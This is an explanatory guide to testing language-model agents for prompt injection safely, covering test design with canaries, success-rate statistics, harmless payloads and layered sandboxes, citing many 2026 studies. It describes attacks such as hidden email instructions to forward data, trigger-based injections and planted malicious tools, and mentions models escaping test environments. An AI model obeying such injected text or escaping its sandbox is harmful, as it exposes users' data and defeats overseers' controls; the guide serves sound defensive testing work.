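# Safe practice in testing language models for prompt injection: sandboxes, consent and the publication of attacks

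## What prompt injection is and how it is tested

Prompt injection means placing instructions in a language model's input so that the model acts against the wishes of its user or of the company that runs the application. A language model is a program that continues the text it is given, called the prompt. The prompt usually mixes text from several people: standing instructions from the developer, a request from the user, and any emails, web pages or files the task requires. One of those emails may contain an instruction to the model, and the model may follow it. In a plain chatbot, the result is an odd answer. The risk is more serious with an agent, a model connected to tools such as a mailbox, a browser or a terminal, because an agent can forward a file or make a payment as instructed.

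The software developer Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022. In 2023 Greshake and colleagues described the variant that now worries people most, in which the application itself fetches the material containing the injected instruction. In *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, his running log of cases, Willison classes prompt injection as an attack on applications built on models. This wording is useful because the same model can be safe in one application and exposed in another. Developers and outside researchers test for the weakness by attacking such applications.

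### One stream of text

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, an older problem. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into an ordinary field of a web page, and a badly built site runs it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the typed text so that the database engine can never treat the text as a command. A language model has no such separation. It takes its whole input as a string of tokens, which are short chunks of text, and predicts the next one.

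*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes how software usually joins the system instructions, the user's request and the tool results into one continuous sequence, with special markers between them to show who wrote each part. Developers can train a model to give the marked parts different weight, but nothing in the architecture enforces the difference, and a stranger's email passes through the same computation as the user's request. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf.

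Even a clean separation would leave hard cases. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that contains a request to send the completed report to a certain address. The request is a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions, but only text to summarise if the user asked for a summary. A filter that processes only the request cannot distinguish the two cases. It would also need information about what the user wanted and which senders the system trusts.

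### Injection and its neighbours

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instruction into the application, as when a customer gets a shop's chatbot to drop the shop's rules. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the instruction in content that the model fetches or receives. The victim is usually the user, who may not see the instruction. A jailbreak is an input by which the user gets a model to break its own rules, typically to produce content that the model's developer has prohibited. It need not involve a third party. Direct injections and jailbreaks can look alike, and people often use the words interchangeably, but a direct injection overrides the operator's instructions, while a jailbreak overrides the model's own rules. A jailbreak test requires only a chat window and the tester's own account. Testing an indirect injection also requires a place to plant the instruction,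 which often belongs to someone else.

Some attacks on agents exploit ordinary software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports one such flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The extension did not verify that a click came from the user, so other software could trigger its built-in tasks. The outcome resembles that of a prompt injection, since a stranger's program could read the user's mail, but the cause is a missing check in conventional code, which a programmer can add.

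### The parts of a test

For example, a tester might target a mail assistant, an agent that can read its user's inbox and write to the calendar. The user asks it to summarise the day's unread mail. One message, sent by the tester, contains a hidden instruction to add a calendar entry titled TEST-4417. If the entry appears, the injection has worked.

The request for a summary is the user task. The message is the carrier, the instruction to create the entry is the payload, and the success check is to look at the calendar after the run. The entry's odd title is a canary, a harmless marker that nobody would have put there by accident.

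*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models in scenarios built from the same four parts. In one scenario, which also concerns mail, the payload has the assistant mark an urgent deadline message as read and leave it out of the summary. The organisers also required that the assistant's final answer not reveal what happened, a condition that simpler tests omit. Users tend to read only that answer, so they are likely to accept the result of a concealed attack as genuine.

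The success check needs as much thought as the payload. AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks, uses ordinary code to check the environment after each run, for example to see whether a message was sent or money was moved. Other tests use a second language model to judge the transcript. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect injection, used both methods and counted 19.6% of attack runs as compromised when a model judged them and 15.4% when fixed rules were applied. In the mail example, checking the calendar is better than searching the assistant's summary for the canary, because the search would also count an assistant as compromised if it had only warned its user about a suspicious line.

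### Attack success rate and repeated attempts

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the injected instruction. If a tester sends the calendar message fifty times and the entry appears once, the rate is 2%. The rate depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues had 271,588 chats, 67,634 attacks that participants chose to submit for judging, and 8,648 successes. They divided successes by chats, which gives an overall rate of about 3.2%. Dividing by submissions would have given 12.8%.

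A low rate per attempt can still mean a high chance of eventual success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent of one another, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, about 18%, for ten attempts and 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, about 87%, for a hundred. Repeated attempts also take little effort. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 points out that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises them.

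Independence is a doubtful assumption, however, and the measurements depart from it in both directions. Weakness tends to be concentrated in a few scenarios. Suppose that, out of 40 scenarios, four fail a fifth of the time and 36 never fail. The average rate is 2%, but after a hundred attempts on each scenario, attacks will have succeeded in only the four weak ones, or 10%, whereas independence would predict 87%. Anthropic's coding test shows a similar pattern. An automated attacker made 200 attempts on each of 40 scenarios, and with Anthropic's injection detectors switched on, 2.05% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. Independence would predict at least one success in about 39 scenarios, but the attacker succeeded in only 18. Success also rises more slowly than independence would predict in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which gives 4.7%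 for one attempt and 63% for a hundred, and in figures that VentureBeat reported for Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface.

Attempts may also be copies of each other. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes two automated attack tools that found thousands of working injections, many of them apparently the same few tricks in new wording. One tool found 7,132 and the other 4,282. When researchers retrained a model on each tool's output, the tool that found more produced the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups they tried.

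Learning from failed attempts can raise an attacker's success rate above what independent attempts would produce. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for browser agents, first replayed fixed injections, which succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks depending on the model. It then let an attacker revise its text after each failure, for up to 64 attempts in all, and success rose to between 30.66% and 95.41%. The final rate for GPT-5.5 was far higher than the first-attempt rate would predict if attempts were independent, but the rate for Claude Sonnet 5 was far lower than predicted.

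| Model and setting | One attempt | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, general benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Fable 5.1, coding, detectors on | 2.05% | 200 | 98% | 45% | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 5, browser, adaptive attacker | 2.05% | 64 | 73% | 31% | *BrowseSafe++* |
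| GPT-5.5, browser, adaptive attacker | 0.49% | 64 | 27% | 65% | *BrowseSafe++* |

The formula is fine for showing why one attempt proves little. It is a poor substitute for making the attempts.

### How well agents resist in 2026

The best agents now withstand most injections. Gray Swan, the security firm that ran the competition, maintains a benchmark built from the attacks its participants find. Anthropic's card, dated September 1, 2026, reports that on this benchmark an attacker succeeds against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of single attempts and 1.0% of the time within fifteen attempts. The fifteen-attempt rate is 4.8% for Claude Opus 5, 9.2% for the strongest rival, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% for most other leading models. Anthropic has an interest in this ranking, and the conditions were not quite equal. The newest Claude models ran with classifiers that sometimes pass a request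 to an older model, while the others ran through public services with whatever safeguards those services had.

Such figures quickly go out of date. In July, *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) cited 2.0% for Opus 5 on the same benchmark. The figure rose to 4.8% in the September version, probably mostly because that version added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, though the classifier arrangements also changed. Newer or larger models do not always do better. In *INFUSE*, attacks succeeded in 8.4% of runs against the small GPT-5-Nano, 12.6% against GPT-5.4 and 26.3% against GPT-5. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 3.2%, but *INFUSE* warns against interpreting this as robustness because a spending cap cut the runs short.

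The setting can matter more than the model. Fable 5.1 scored 1.0% on the benchmark, but without detectors, the automated attacker succeeded against it at least once in 31 of the 40 coding scenarios. Anthropic calls that test deliberately permissive because the attacker had trained on the same scenarios and real attackers rarely get 200 unnoticed tries. According to VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, but 17.8% of first attempts succeeded on a graphical interface. Willison recounts an experiment in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to send email attacks to a mail assistant running on the same model. About 6,000 attempts failed to extract its secret.

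In several 2026 tests, no injection succeeded. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successes across 129 browser scenarios, and Willison cites an evaluation commissioned by Anthropic in which all 720 attempts against Claude models in its coding tool failed. If those 720 attempts were independent, the result is still statistically compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4%, which would give an attacker roughly a one in three chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts. If the attempts were near-copies of one another, the result is even weaker evidence of a low success rate. Willison found the news encouraging but asked for independent confirmation, and he still advises against deploying a system in which an injection could do irreversible damage.

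Prompt injection has no complete fix, and David C thinks there may never be one. Developers can train models to put the user's instructions first, mark untrusted text more clearly, or scan for suspicious content. Each of these makes a successful attack less likely, but none creates the boundary between instructions and data that a database has. Schneier calls prevention impossible in the general case. A reader objected under his post that other architectures might treat trusted and untrusted text differently, which seems fair because the case against a fix rests on how present models work. For now, controls outside the model give firmer protection. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) reports tests with two small openly available models. The models proposed the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of attack runs, while a conventional program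 that checked every action against the user's task let through 1.3% and 7.7%.

### Whom a test touches

No finite number of failed attacks shows that an agent is safe, so testers keep sending more, and these attacks reach people besides the tester. In the mail example, the model provider is the company whose model reads the message, and it processes every attempt on its servers. The application operator built the assistant and gave it access to the calendar. The account holder owns the mailbox and the calendar, and finds the entry TEST-4417 among real appointments. The platform hosting the carrier is the mail service; with other carriers it might be a code repository or a web forum. A bystander is anyone affected who has no part in the test, such as a colleague who is automatically invited because the new entry lists her as a guest.

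One company or person may fill several of these roles. Irarrázaval was both operator and account holder, and he had asked for the attacks. Google still suspended the account because of the volume of incoming mail, and the model's replies cost him about $500.

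## The harm a test can do and how to make its payload harmless

A prompt injection test is harmless if its success changes nothing of value to anyone but the tester. The definition assumes success because testers have to plan for it. The calendar test is harmless when the tester owns both the mailbox and the calendar. If the same message were sent to a stranger's assistant and succeeded, it would leave the stranger with a false appointment and perhaps no free slot for a real one.

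### What other people can lose

A data leak is the hardest harm to repair. A mailbox holds messages from other people, so a test that extracts one real message can expose someone who has never heard of the assistant. The tester can delete her own copy, but she may already have read it, and other copies may remain in the sent folder and in the logs of the mail service and the model provider.

Unwanted actions range from a calendar entry, which the account holder can delete, to a payment or a sent email, which he usually cannot take back. He may not notice the action if he checks only whether his work was done. In *Log-To-Leak*, Hu, Fan and colleagues (2026) placed instructions in a tool's description, which an agent reads to learn what the tool does. The instructions made the agent finish the user's work and then copy the conversation to the attacker. In 16 of 18 combinations of model and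 service, the share of user tasks completed changed by at most 6.63 percentage points.

Tests also cost money. An operator usually pays the model provider by the amount of text processed, and an agent that follows an injected instruction may take many extra steps. Failed attempts cost money too, as Irarrázaval's $500 bill shows.

A test can cause harm after it ends, because many agents save notes between conversations and an injected instruction can end up among them. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) measured how often such an instruction still worked in a later session, after the agent had answered ordinary questions about clean documents. In several settings, the success rate remained high after five of these exchanges. A tester who only closes the chat may therefore leave behind an instruction that the agent follows later, while the account holder is doing something else.

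Test content can also reach other people's agents. If the tester puts an injected instruction on a public web page, in a code repository comment or in the description of a shared tool, any agent that reads it may follow it, using its own user's data and permissions. The tester does not know who these users are and cannot warn them.

### Turning a data-theft test into a canary test

Suppose the tester wants to know whether a stranger's email can make the mail assistant pass on confidential messages. A crude test is to email a colleague who uses the assistant and hide an instruction in the message to forward his latest bank statement. If this works, the tester has stolen his bank statement. She can avoid this by replacing each part of the test with something harmless.

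The tester starts with an account of her own, preferably a new mailbox, because her everyday one contains other people's messages and a list of their addresses. She connects the assistant only to the new mailbox.

She then fills the mailbox with invented data, including a statement from a bank that does not exist. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark of indirect injection, uses only fictional people, organisations and records. Invented data should look real, but the tester has to check that it belongs to nobody, because a phone or card number typed at random may be someone's.

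The payload is an instruction for the assistant to forward this statement to a second mailbox, which the tester also owns. A made-up address would be a mistake, because someone else may own its domain and the tester could not see whether the message arrived.

The statement contains an account reference, TEST-9052, which serves as a canary. The tester keeps this reference out of the payload, because the assistant could otherwise copy it from there without opening the statement, and its arrival would prove only that the assistant had obeyed. She can put a different canary, TEST-9053, in the payload as the subject line for the forwarded message. If a message arrives with TEST-9053 but without TEST-9052, the assistant followed the instruction but failed to send the data. Hu and colleagues measured these two outcomes separately. Depending on the model and service, agents made the unauthorised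 call in 62.64% to 100% of runs, and the accuracy of the data they passed on ranged from 76.55% to 95.64%.

A program can check whether an attack succeeded, but the result depends on which parts of the log it searches. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) counts a success only if the target string appears in the details of an action, such as the text of an email the agent sends. Like the calendar check, this ignores mere warnings, but the list of actions includes web searches, so an agent that looked up a suspicious string would count as compromised. Exact matching can also miss real successes, for example if the assistant forwards the statement but reformats the reference. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that four of the five benchmarks it reviewed rely mainly on strict matching and argues that they therefore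 understate attack success. Because automated checks can err in both directions, the tester should also read some of the logs herself.

Under the rule of least proof, she stops once she has enough evidence to convince whoever must fix the flaw. One arrival of TEST-9052 is enough, so she does not need to find out what else the assistant would send. Sometimes she can stop earlier, when the assistant tries to forward the message but before anything leaves the mailbox. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports a strict measure, which requires the agent to complete the attacker's goal with the right details, and a relaxed one, which also counts attempts. An attempt proves that the model accepted the instruction, though a later control, such as a request for the user's approval, might still have stopped the action.

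Gray Swan's test in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also kept the action short. The firm took 85 recorded agent runs, replayed each one to the model from the point of injection, and chose goals an agent could accomplish in a single turn. The report warns that replaying a run recorded with one model on another can produce unexpected behaviour, which can make the test less accurate.

Estimating a success rate takes many attempts. The tester can choose the number in advance and run them all in her own mailbox. More attempts cost more, but repeated successes there expose nothing that the first did not.

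Afterwards she deletes the carrier, the forwarded message, the conversation and anything the assistant has saved to memory. Deleting the email alone would leave a saved instruction in place. The canaries should appear nowhere else, so she can search both mailboxes and the assistant's memory for them to find anything she missed. She then opens a new session and repeats the original request, in case the assistant has saved the instruction in other words. She cannot clear the provider's logs, but they contain nobody's secrets because the test data was invented. She should keep her own record of the test, since the company that has to fix the flaw may need it.

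### A test on nine live products

A commercial product is harder to test safely than an environment invented for a benchmark, because its servers, and often its tools, are real. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Tel Aviv University, September 2026), Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues tested nine such products: Google Assistant and eight coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. They studied trigger-based injections, which do nothing when the agent first reads them and take effect later in the conversation, once a condition the attacker chose is met.

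The researchers created test accounts on the products. For each trial, they placed a payload in the introductory file of a code repository they controlled, asked the agent to download and read the repository, and then sent an ordinary follow-up message. A trial counted as a success if fake confidential data they had planted arrived at an address they controlled. They ran 30 such trials on each product and another 30 using the same two steps with an injection that asked for immediate action. They report that they accessed no other user's data and disrupted no service.

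The trigger-based injections succeeded in 43% to 83% of trials, depending on the product, and the immediate ones succeeded in at most 3%. Running few trials limited the load on the companies' servers but made the figures imprecise. A measured rate of 43% is compatible with a true rate between 27% and 61%, and a measured rate of zero is compatible with a true rate as high as 11%. Several of the products also ran small, fast models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so the rates are weak evidence of how those companies' strongest systems would perform.

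Invented data did not remove every risk. The outcomes listed for Google Assistant include revealing the user's location, streaming video and deleting calendar events. A tester can make up a password, but a location or a camera picture comes from a real device. Tests that expose either one need a spare device in a place that reveals nothing about anyone.

The paper describes no clean-up, which matters particularly with trigger-based injections because, once the agent has read the file, the instruction remains in the conversation history and can take effect after the tester removes the file. If the repository is public, other people's coding agents can also read the file until the tester takes it down.

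### Whether a harmless payload measures the right thing

The main objection to canary tests is that a model's response to a harmless instruction may not predict its response to a damaging one. A model might add a pointless calendar entry yet refuse to forward a bank statement, in which case the test overstates the danger. The test can also understate the danger, because a model may ignore a pointless instruction that has nothing to do with the user's request and still accept a damaging one that fits the task.

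Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, found evidence for this second error. In one example, the user asks for an announcement of a workshop that begins at 10 a.m. An injected instruction to print the word HACKED makes the model abandon the task, while an instruction to give the time as 11 a.m. produces an announcement that looks right but has the wrong time. They tested seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, with three attempts per task. On language tasks such as answering questions and summarising, the rate at which at least one attempt succeeded was 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points higher for payloads designed to cause a plausible error than for payloads from a standard set of unrelated goals. For payloads designed to cause a harmful outcome related to the task, such as adding a private phone number to the announcement, it was 1.7 to 17.3 points higher.

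The clearest case was Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The unrelated goals succeeded on 3.2% of tasks, the plausible errors on 36.7% and the related harmful outcomes on 18.4%. A tester who had used only unrelated payloads would have thought this model nearly safe. However, the comparison mainly shows the effect of how well a payload fits the task. It is weaker evidence about severity, because the unrelated goals included both harmless ones, such as a line of advertising, and damaging ones, such as changing the user's password. The related harmful outcomes succeeded half as often as the plausible errors, which suggests that severity may matter, but the two sets used different instructions, and an error can also be harmful.

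*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), varied severity more directly. It tested five payloads on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024. The mildest had the agent send an innocuous email to a stranger. The most severe had it email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely between payloads. Running a malicious program, one of the most dangerous outcomes, succeeded often, while stealing the files succeeded rarely. When CAISI repeated each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80% and the rates for individual payloads changed considerably. The model is now old, but the results show that severity alone does not determine whether an agent complies.

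Szczepaniak and colleagues found similar differences on newer models. Besides the live products, they tested trigger-based injections in AgentDojo's simulated environments. The table gives success rates for five of their nine goals, with roughly 100 trials for each goal and model.

| What the payload sought | Llama-3.1-70B | Grok-4.20 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let an outsider into a chat workspace | 75% | 47% | 17% | 15% |
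| Make or alter a payment | 42% | 36% | 38% | 25% |
| Send out private data | 13% | 22% | 15% | 6% |
| Delete emails or files | 0% | 16% | 21% | 11% |
| Book unwanted hotels, restaurants or cars | 0% | 64% | 8% | 41% |

Unwanted bookings are arguably the mildest of these outcomes. Attempts to cause them succeeded more often than attempts at any other goal against Grok-4.20, but never succeeded against Llama-3.1-70B. No single canary could have predicted both results. But each goal also had its own tools and type of document, so some of the variation may be unrelated to severity.

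The objection also assumes that models recognise damaging payloads and refuse them. *INFUSE* casts doubt on this, because explicit refusals were rare across its 41,824 attack runs on 19 models. Models can, however, ignore an instruction without saying so, and some do object. Two Qwen models tested by Szczepaniak and colleagues often flagged the injected text as a phishing attempt and followed the workspace goal almost exclusively. An attack can also fail because the agent delays acting. In *Render Before Reading*, no attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded under the default settings, but the logs showed that the model often put off financial actions because details were missing. The researchers therefore told it to act without asking for clarification. Without that change, they might have mistaken the delays for resistance to the attacks.

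To isolate the effect of severity, a test would need matched pairs of payloads, one harmful and one harmless, that use the same tools in the same task. AgentHarm, a benchmark of requests typed directly by users, uses such pairs. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) describes AgentHarm's 176 harmful requests and 176 benign counterparts. Neither CAISI nor Gong and colleagues paired their injections this way, so the size of the error in a canary test remains unknown.

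A tester does not have to wait for that answer, because a realistic payload can target fake assets. CAISI's ransom demand concerned simulated files, and its malicious program ran in an isolated container standing in for the user's computer. *NetInjectBench* (2026) tests agents that manage computer networks and gives them mock tools, so a successful attack cannot affect a working network. In the mail example, the assistant receives a serious request to forward a bank statement, and only the tester knows the bank does not exist. Fake assets seem a good answer to the objection, since the model responds to what it reads and the harm depends on what the tools can reach.

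*Beyond Instruction Override* describes its attacks as safer because they do not carry over to real deployments unless someone redesigns them. For the same reason, though, a success rate measured in a simulated office may not hold for a commercial assistant with other tools and safeguards. Testing the real product with invented data, as Szczepaniak and colleagues did, reduces this uncertainty.

A realistic payload is also more dangerous than a canary if its carrier escapes. An instruction to forward "the latest bank statement" would work in anyone's mailbox. The tester can reduce the risk by naming the invented bank, whose statements exist only in her mailbox. Where strangers' agents might still read the carrier, she should use a canary and claim only that outside text can make this agent act. She can test whether the agent would also send the statement by using her own mailbox or a copy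 of the application cut off from the network.

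## How to build a sandbox for prompt injection tests

A spare mailbox full of invented messages protects other people's data, but it does not limit what the assistant can reach. If the assistant can also run commands on the tester's laptop or open web pages, an injection can use those abilities in ways the tester did not intend. A sandbox limits them with several layers, because each layer stops only some harms. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude models gained access to real computer systems during tests in a third-party environment, where the protection had consisted largely of one layer, the configuration of the environment.

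### The machine, the network and the keys

An agent that writes code needs a computer to run it on. The usual choice is a container, which gives a program its own files and processes but shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the machine. A container keeps an agent away from the tester's documents, but it protects less well against code that attacks the kernel, because a successful attack gives that code control of everything the kernel runs. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, therefore offers stronger isolation on Hawk, its testing platform. METR's *Isolation Levels* lists options including small virtual machines, each with its own kernel.

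A container is enough for a mail assistant that can only read messages, send them and edit a calendar, because it has no obvious way to attack a kernel. A coding agent can run any program it writes, so an extra boundary beyond the container is worth having. *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), introduces a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of containers.

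An isolated machine can still send data out, so the sandbox also has to block outbound traffic. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* says that a sandbox on Hawk can by default reach only the other containers in the same test and an internal directory of names. Any other access has to be explicitly enabled.

A network block works whatever the model decides. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. The prompt told the agent to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and it did so in 24 of 25 repetitions. Anthropic's defences within the model rely on what the user wants, and here the instruction came from the user. Blocking the outgoing request would have stopped the credentials from leaving every time.

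Many tests block network access except to a few named sites, such as the service from which the agent installs software. The agent can then send anything those sites accept out of the sandbox. METR gives the example of an upload to a package index, a public library of software. Anthropic learned of a similar problem in its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, from an outside report. The agent's network filter had to allow Anthropic's own service, and an injection could send a user's files through that service to someone else's account. Anthropic has since changed the filter to check the account as well as the destination. For a prompt injection test, copying a service into the sandbox is safer than allowing access to the real one.

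A network block covers only what runs inside the sandbox. Some model providers run web search and code execution on their own servers, and METR warns that a sandbox's network rules do not apply to these tools. If web search is on, a mail assistant in a sealed container could still read live pages, which may contain injections written by strangers, and could put confidential text into a search query. Testers should turn these tools off unless they intend to test them.

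Keys and passwords should be kept outside the sandbox, where no injected instruction can make the agent reveal them. Inspect, AISI's free testing framework, makes this easy. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (2025) describes how the program that runs the test stays outside the sandbox and sends commands into it when the model asks for them. Hawk, which METR built on Inspect, works the same way and also rejects any test configuration that contains a provider's key.

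An agent can misuse a real service even if it never sees the password or key. If a program outside the sandbox adds the tester's real mail password to each request, for example, the agent can still send real mail. Only fake or copied tools remove this risk.

### Tools, memory, logs and the off switch

A fake tool gives a plausible reply without acting. For instance, a fake send function reports that it has sent the message but only stores it in a list. A replica is real software, such as a mail server, that the tester runs herself and nobody else uses. Either one limits an injection to consequences she can undo, provided she knows where the tool runs. AISI's *Sandboxing*, part of the documentation for Inspect, warns that adding a sandbox does not move the tools into it. Only the commands that a tool explicitly passes to the sandbox run there. The rest of the tool's code runs alongside the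 test program and may have internet access.

Between runs, the tester should restore the whole environment from a clean copy, because an agent can spread an injection to places the tester did not put it. *EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents that write their own tools and save them to a library. The researchers planted eight malicious tools among 232 ordinary ones, and the agents copied the malicious code into new tools. When the researchers removed the planted tools after the first round, the infection persisted in three of the six models. The agent running Qwen3-Coder-Next still wrote a new malicious tool on 68% of tasks in the fifth round, working only from copies it had written itself. Restoring the original library removes these copies, but the tester cannot restore any memory that a provider keeps on its servers.

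To see what an injection did, the tester needs a log of what the model read as well as its actions. Anthropic points out that once an injected instruction has taken effect, the log of actions shows only an authorised call that succeeded. Size limits can also remove evidence. By default, Inspect's built-in sandboxes keep only the last 10 megabytes of a command's output and may not warn that the rest was dropped, so a canary near the start of a very long output would be lost. AISI advises writing such output to a file instead.

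The finished log is a hazard because it contains the payload. When Anthropic's staff posted their exercise's malicious prompt in the company chat, someone pointed out that internal agents read that chat. The staff added a canary to the thread to detect whether an agent picked up the prompt. Testers can avoid this problem by storing logs where no assistant reads them.

The controls for stopping a run should sit outside the sandbox, where the agent cannot interfere with them. Automatic limits on steps, time and spending end runs that nobody is watching. For manual stops, Hawk has one command that ends a run gracefully and another that tears it down immediately. METR also suggests that a person review tool calls during high-risk runs, but this is hard to sustain over hundreds of runs. Anthropic found, for example, that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests. Since the incidents,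 Anthropic has also used a classifier that blocks attempts to break out of a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. The network block is still necessary because stopping a run cannot recall a message that has already left the sandbox.

### A wrapper for malicious code

Wu and colleagues ran about 8,500 trials with planted tools, many of which carried code for stealing keys. That code always ran inside a wrapper, a small program that prepared a harmless environment for it.

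The wrapper clears the environment variables, which are named values that programs inherit from the machine and that developers often use to store keys. It then adds placeholders whose names begin with FAKE_, so code that collects keys finds only these. For each run, it also creates a new temporary home directory, the folder where programs normally keep a user's settings and passwords, and fills it with fake credential files. Files left there by one run therefore cannot affect the next. The payload sends what it collects to 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses to connect to itself. A receiving program at that address detects the contact, and the data never leaves the machine.

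The researchers also removed the destructive part of the more dangerous payloads. Their imitation ransomware changes at most five dummy files in a scratch folder, and their imitation cryptominer performs a thousand short calculations instead of using a victim's computer to earn digital currency.

This set-up let them follow an attack to its last step. They counted separately how often an agent copied the malicious code and how often that code contacted the receiver. In the main experiment, nearly every copy ran and contacted the receiver.

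The four measures leave some gaps. Clearing the variables and replacing the home directory remove secrets from the usual places, but code can still read any file elsewhere on the disk that its user account may open. The local address only determines where the supplied payload sends its data, so other code, such as something the agent writes itself, could still contact the internet. The paper states that external egress was impossible, but that also requires a network block. Anyone who reuses the wrapper should run it in a container that has no internet access and holds no real files.

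### Rules from Anthropic and AISI

On August 31, 2026, Anthropic published the practices it now expects of organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking. By default, these tests should run in a hardened sandbox without internet access. The sandbox may connect only to the model's application programming interface (API), through which the test program sends text to the model and receives its replies. The API keys stay outside the sandbox, and the evaluator checks the configuration before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator first work out whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of bounds.

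Before the evaluation starts, the evaluator also has the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox. The model examines the configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The trial runs under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic wants the trial to be long because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs. If a model finds a flaw once in a thousand attempts, and the attempts are independent, 50 trial attempts have only about a 5% chance of revealing it, while an evaluation of a thousand runs has about a 63% chance. The same set of rules also covers how to word the model's limits, solvable tasks and live monitoring.

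The practices do not apply to customers who use models with normal safeguards, so they do not cover most tests of a commercial mail assistant. The closed network and the configuration check are still worth adopting because they take little effort. The escape trial is useful mainly for agents that can run code.

AISI's guidance covers a wider range of tests and leaves more to judgement. It classifies isolation along three axes: tooling (which tools the model may use and whether it can run code), host (whether the model could escape to the host machine or damage it) and network (which outside systems the model can reach). The right level can differ between axes. The mail assistant needs little host isolation because it runs no code, but it needs strict network isolation because its job includes sending messages. AISI intends the senior person responsible for a test and its technical lead to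 decide these levels case by case.

According to the Inspect documentation, if the tester supplies no configuration file, Inspect generates one that disables the network. If she supplies her own, perhaps only to add memory, it replaces the generated file, and the container software returns to its default of allowing outgoing internet traffic unless she disables the network again herself. This is why a check before every evaluation is worthwhile. Hawk's strict level protects better against mistakes because, according to METR, it will not start a run if it cannot apply one of its controls.

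AISI also warns against giving a sandbox write access to folders on the tester's machine. An agent with that access could edit the configuration file and give later runs more privileges, so Inspect blocks it unless the tester overrides the block. The tester also has to install security updates for the container software, because Inspect checks only that the software has the features it needs. An ordinary user account inside the container is not a reliable barrier, since a capable model may obtain administrator rights there. Inspect gives each test case its own sandbox and deletes it afterwards, but an interrupted run can leave containers that the tester has to remove. Inspect's "local" environment provides no sandbox.

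### Simulated tools, copied sites and live products

Where a tester runs the test determines how many of these layers she needs and how many she can control. AgentDojo's simulated tools need the fewest. When an agent in its banking environment makes a transfer, a function changes data in the program's memory, without any bank or network. The tester can reset everything by reloading the data, and she pays only for calls to the model, even over thousands of runs. But this simplicity makes the result less realistic. A mail tool that returns tidy text leaves out the formatting, attachments, spam filter and approval screens of a real product, any of which could affect whether an injection works.

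A sandbox can use a second language model to simulate tool calls, as some of Anthropic's experiments did for every call. The agent can then attempt actions that nobody has written a function for, but the second model may invent results that no real system would return.

WASP, a benchmark that researchers at Meta published in 2025, instead uses copies of real sites on the tester's own servers. A web agent works on a copy of the code-hosting site GitLab and on a forum modelled on Reddit, and the injected instructions appear in content that an ordinary user could post. The agent has to navigate menus, forms and long pages, so the test shows whether it keeps following an injection through all the steps the attack needs. Agents in WASP often began to follow an injected instruction but failed to complete the attacker's goal. A simulation in which one function call completes the attack could miss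 that difference.

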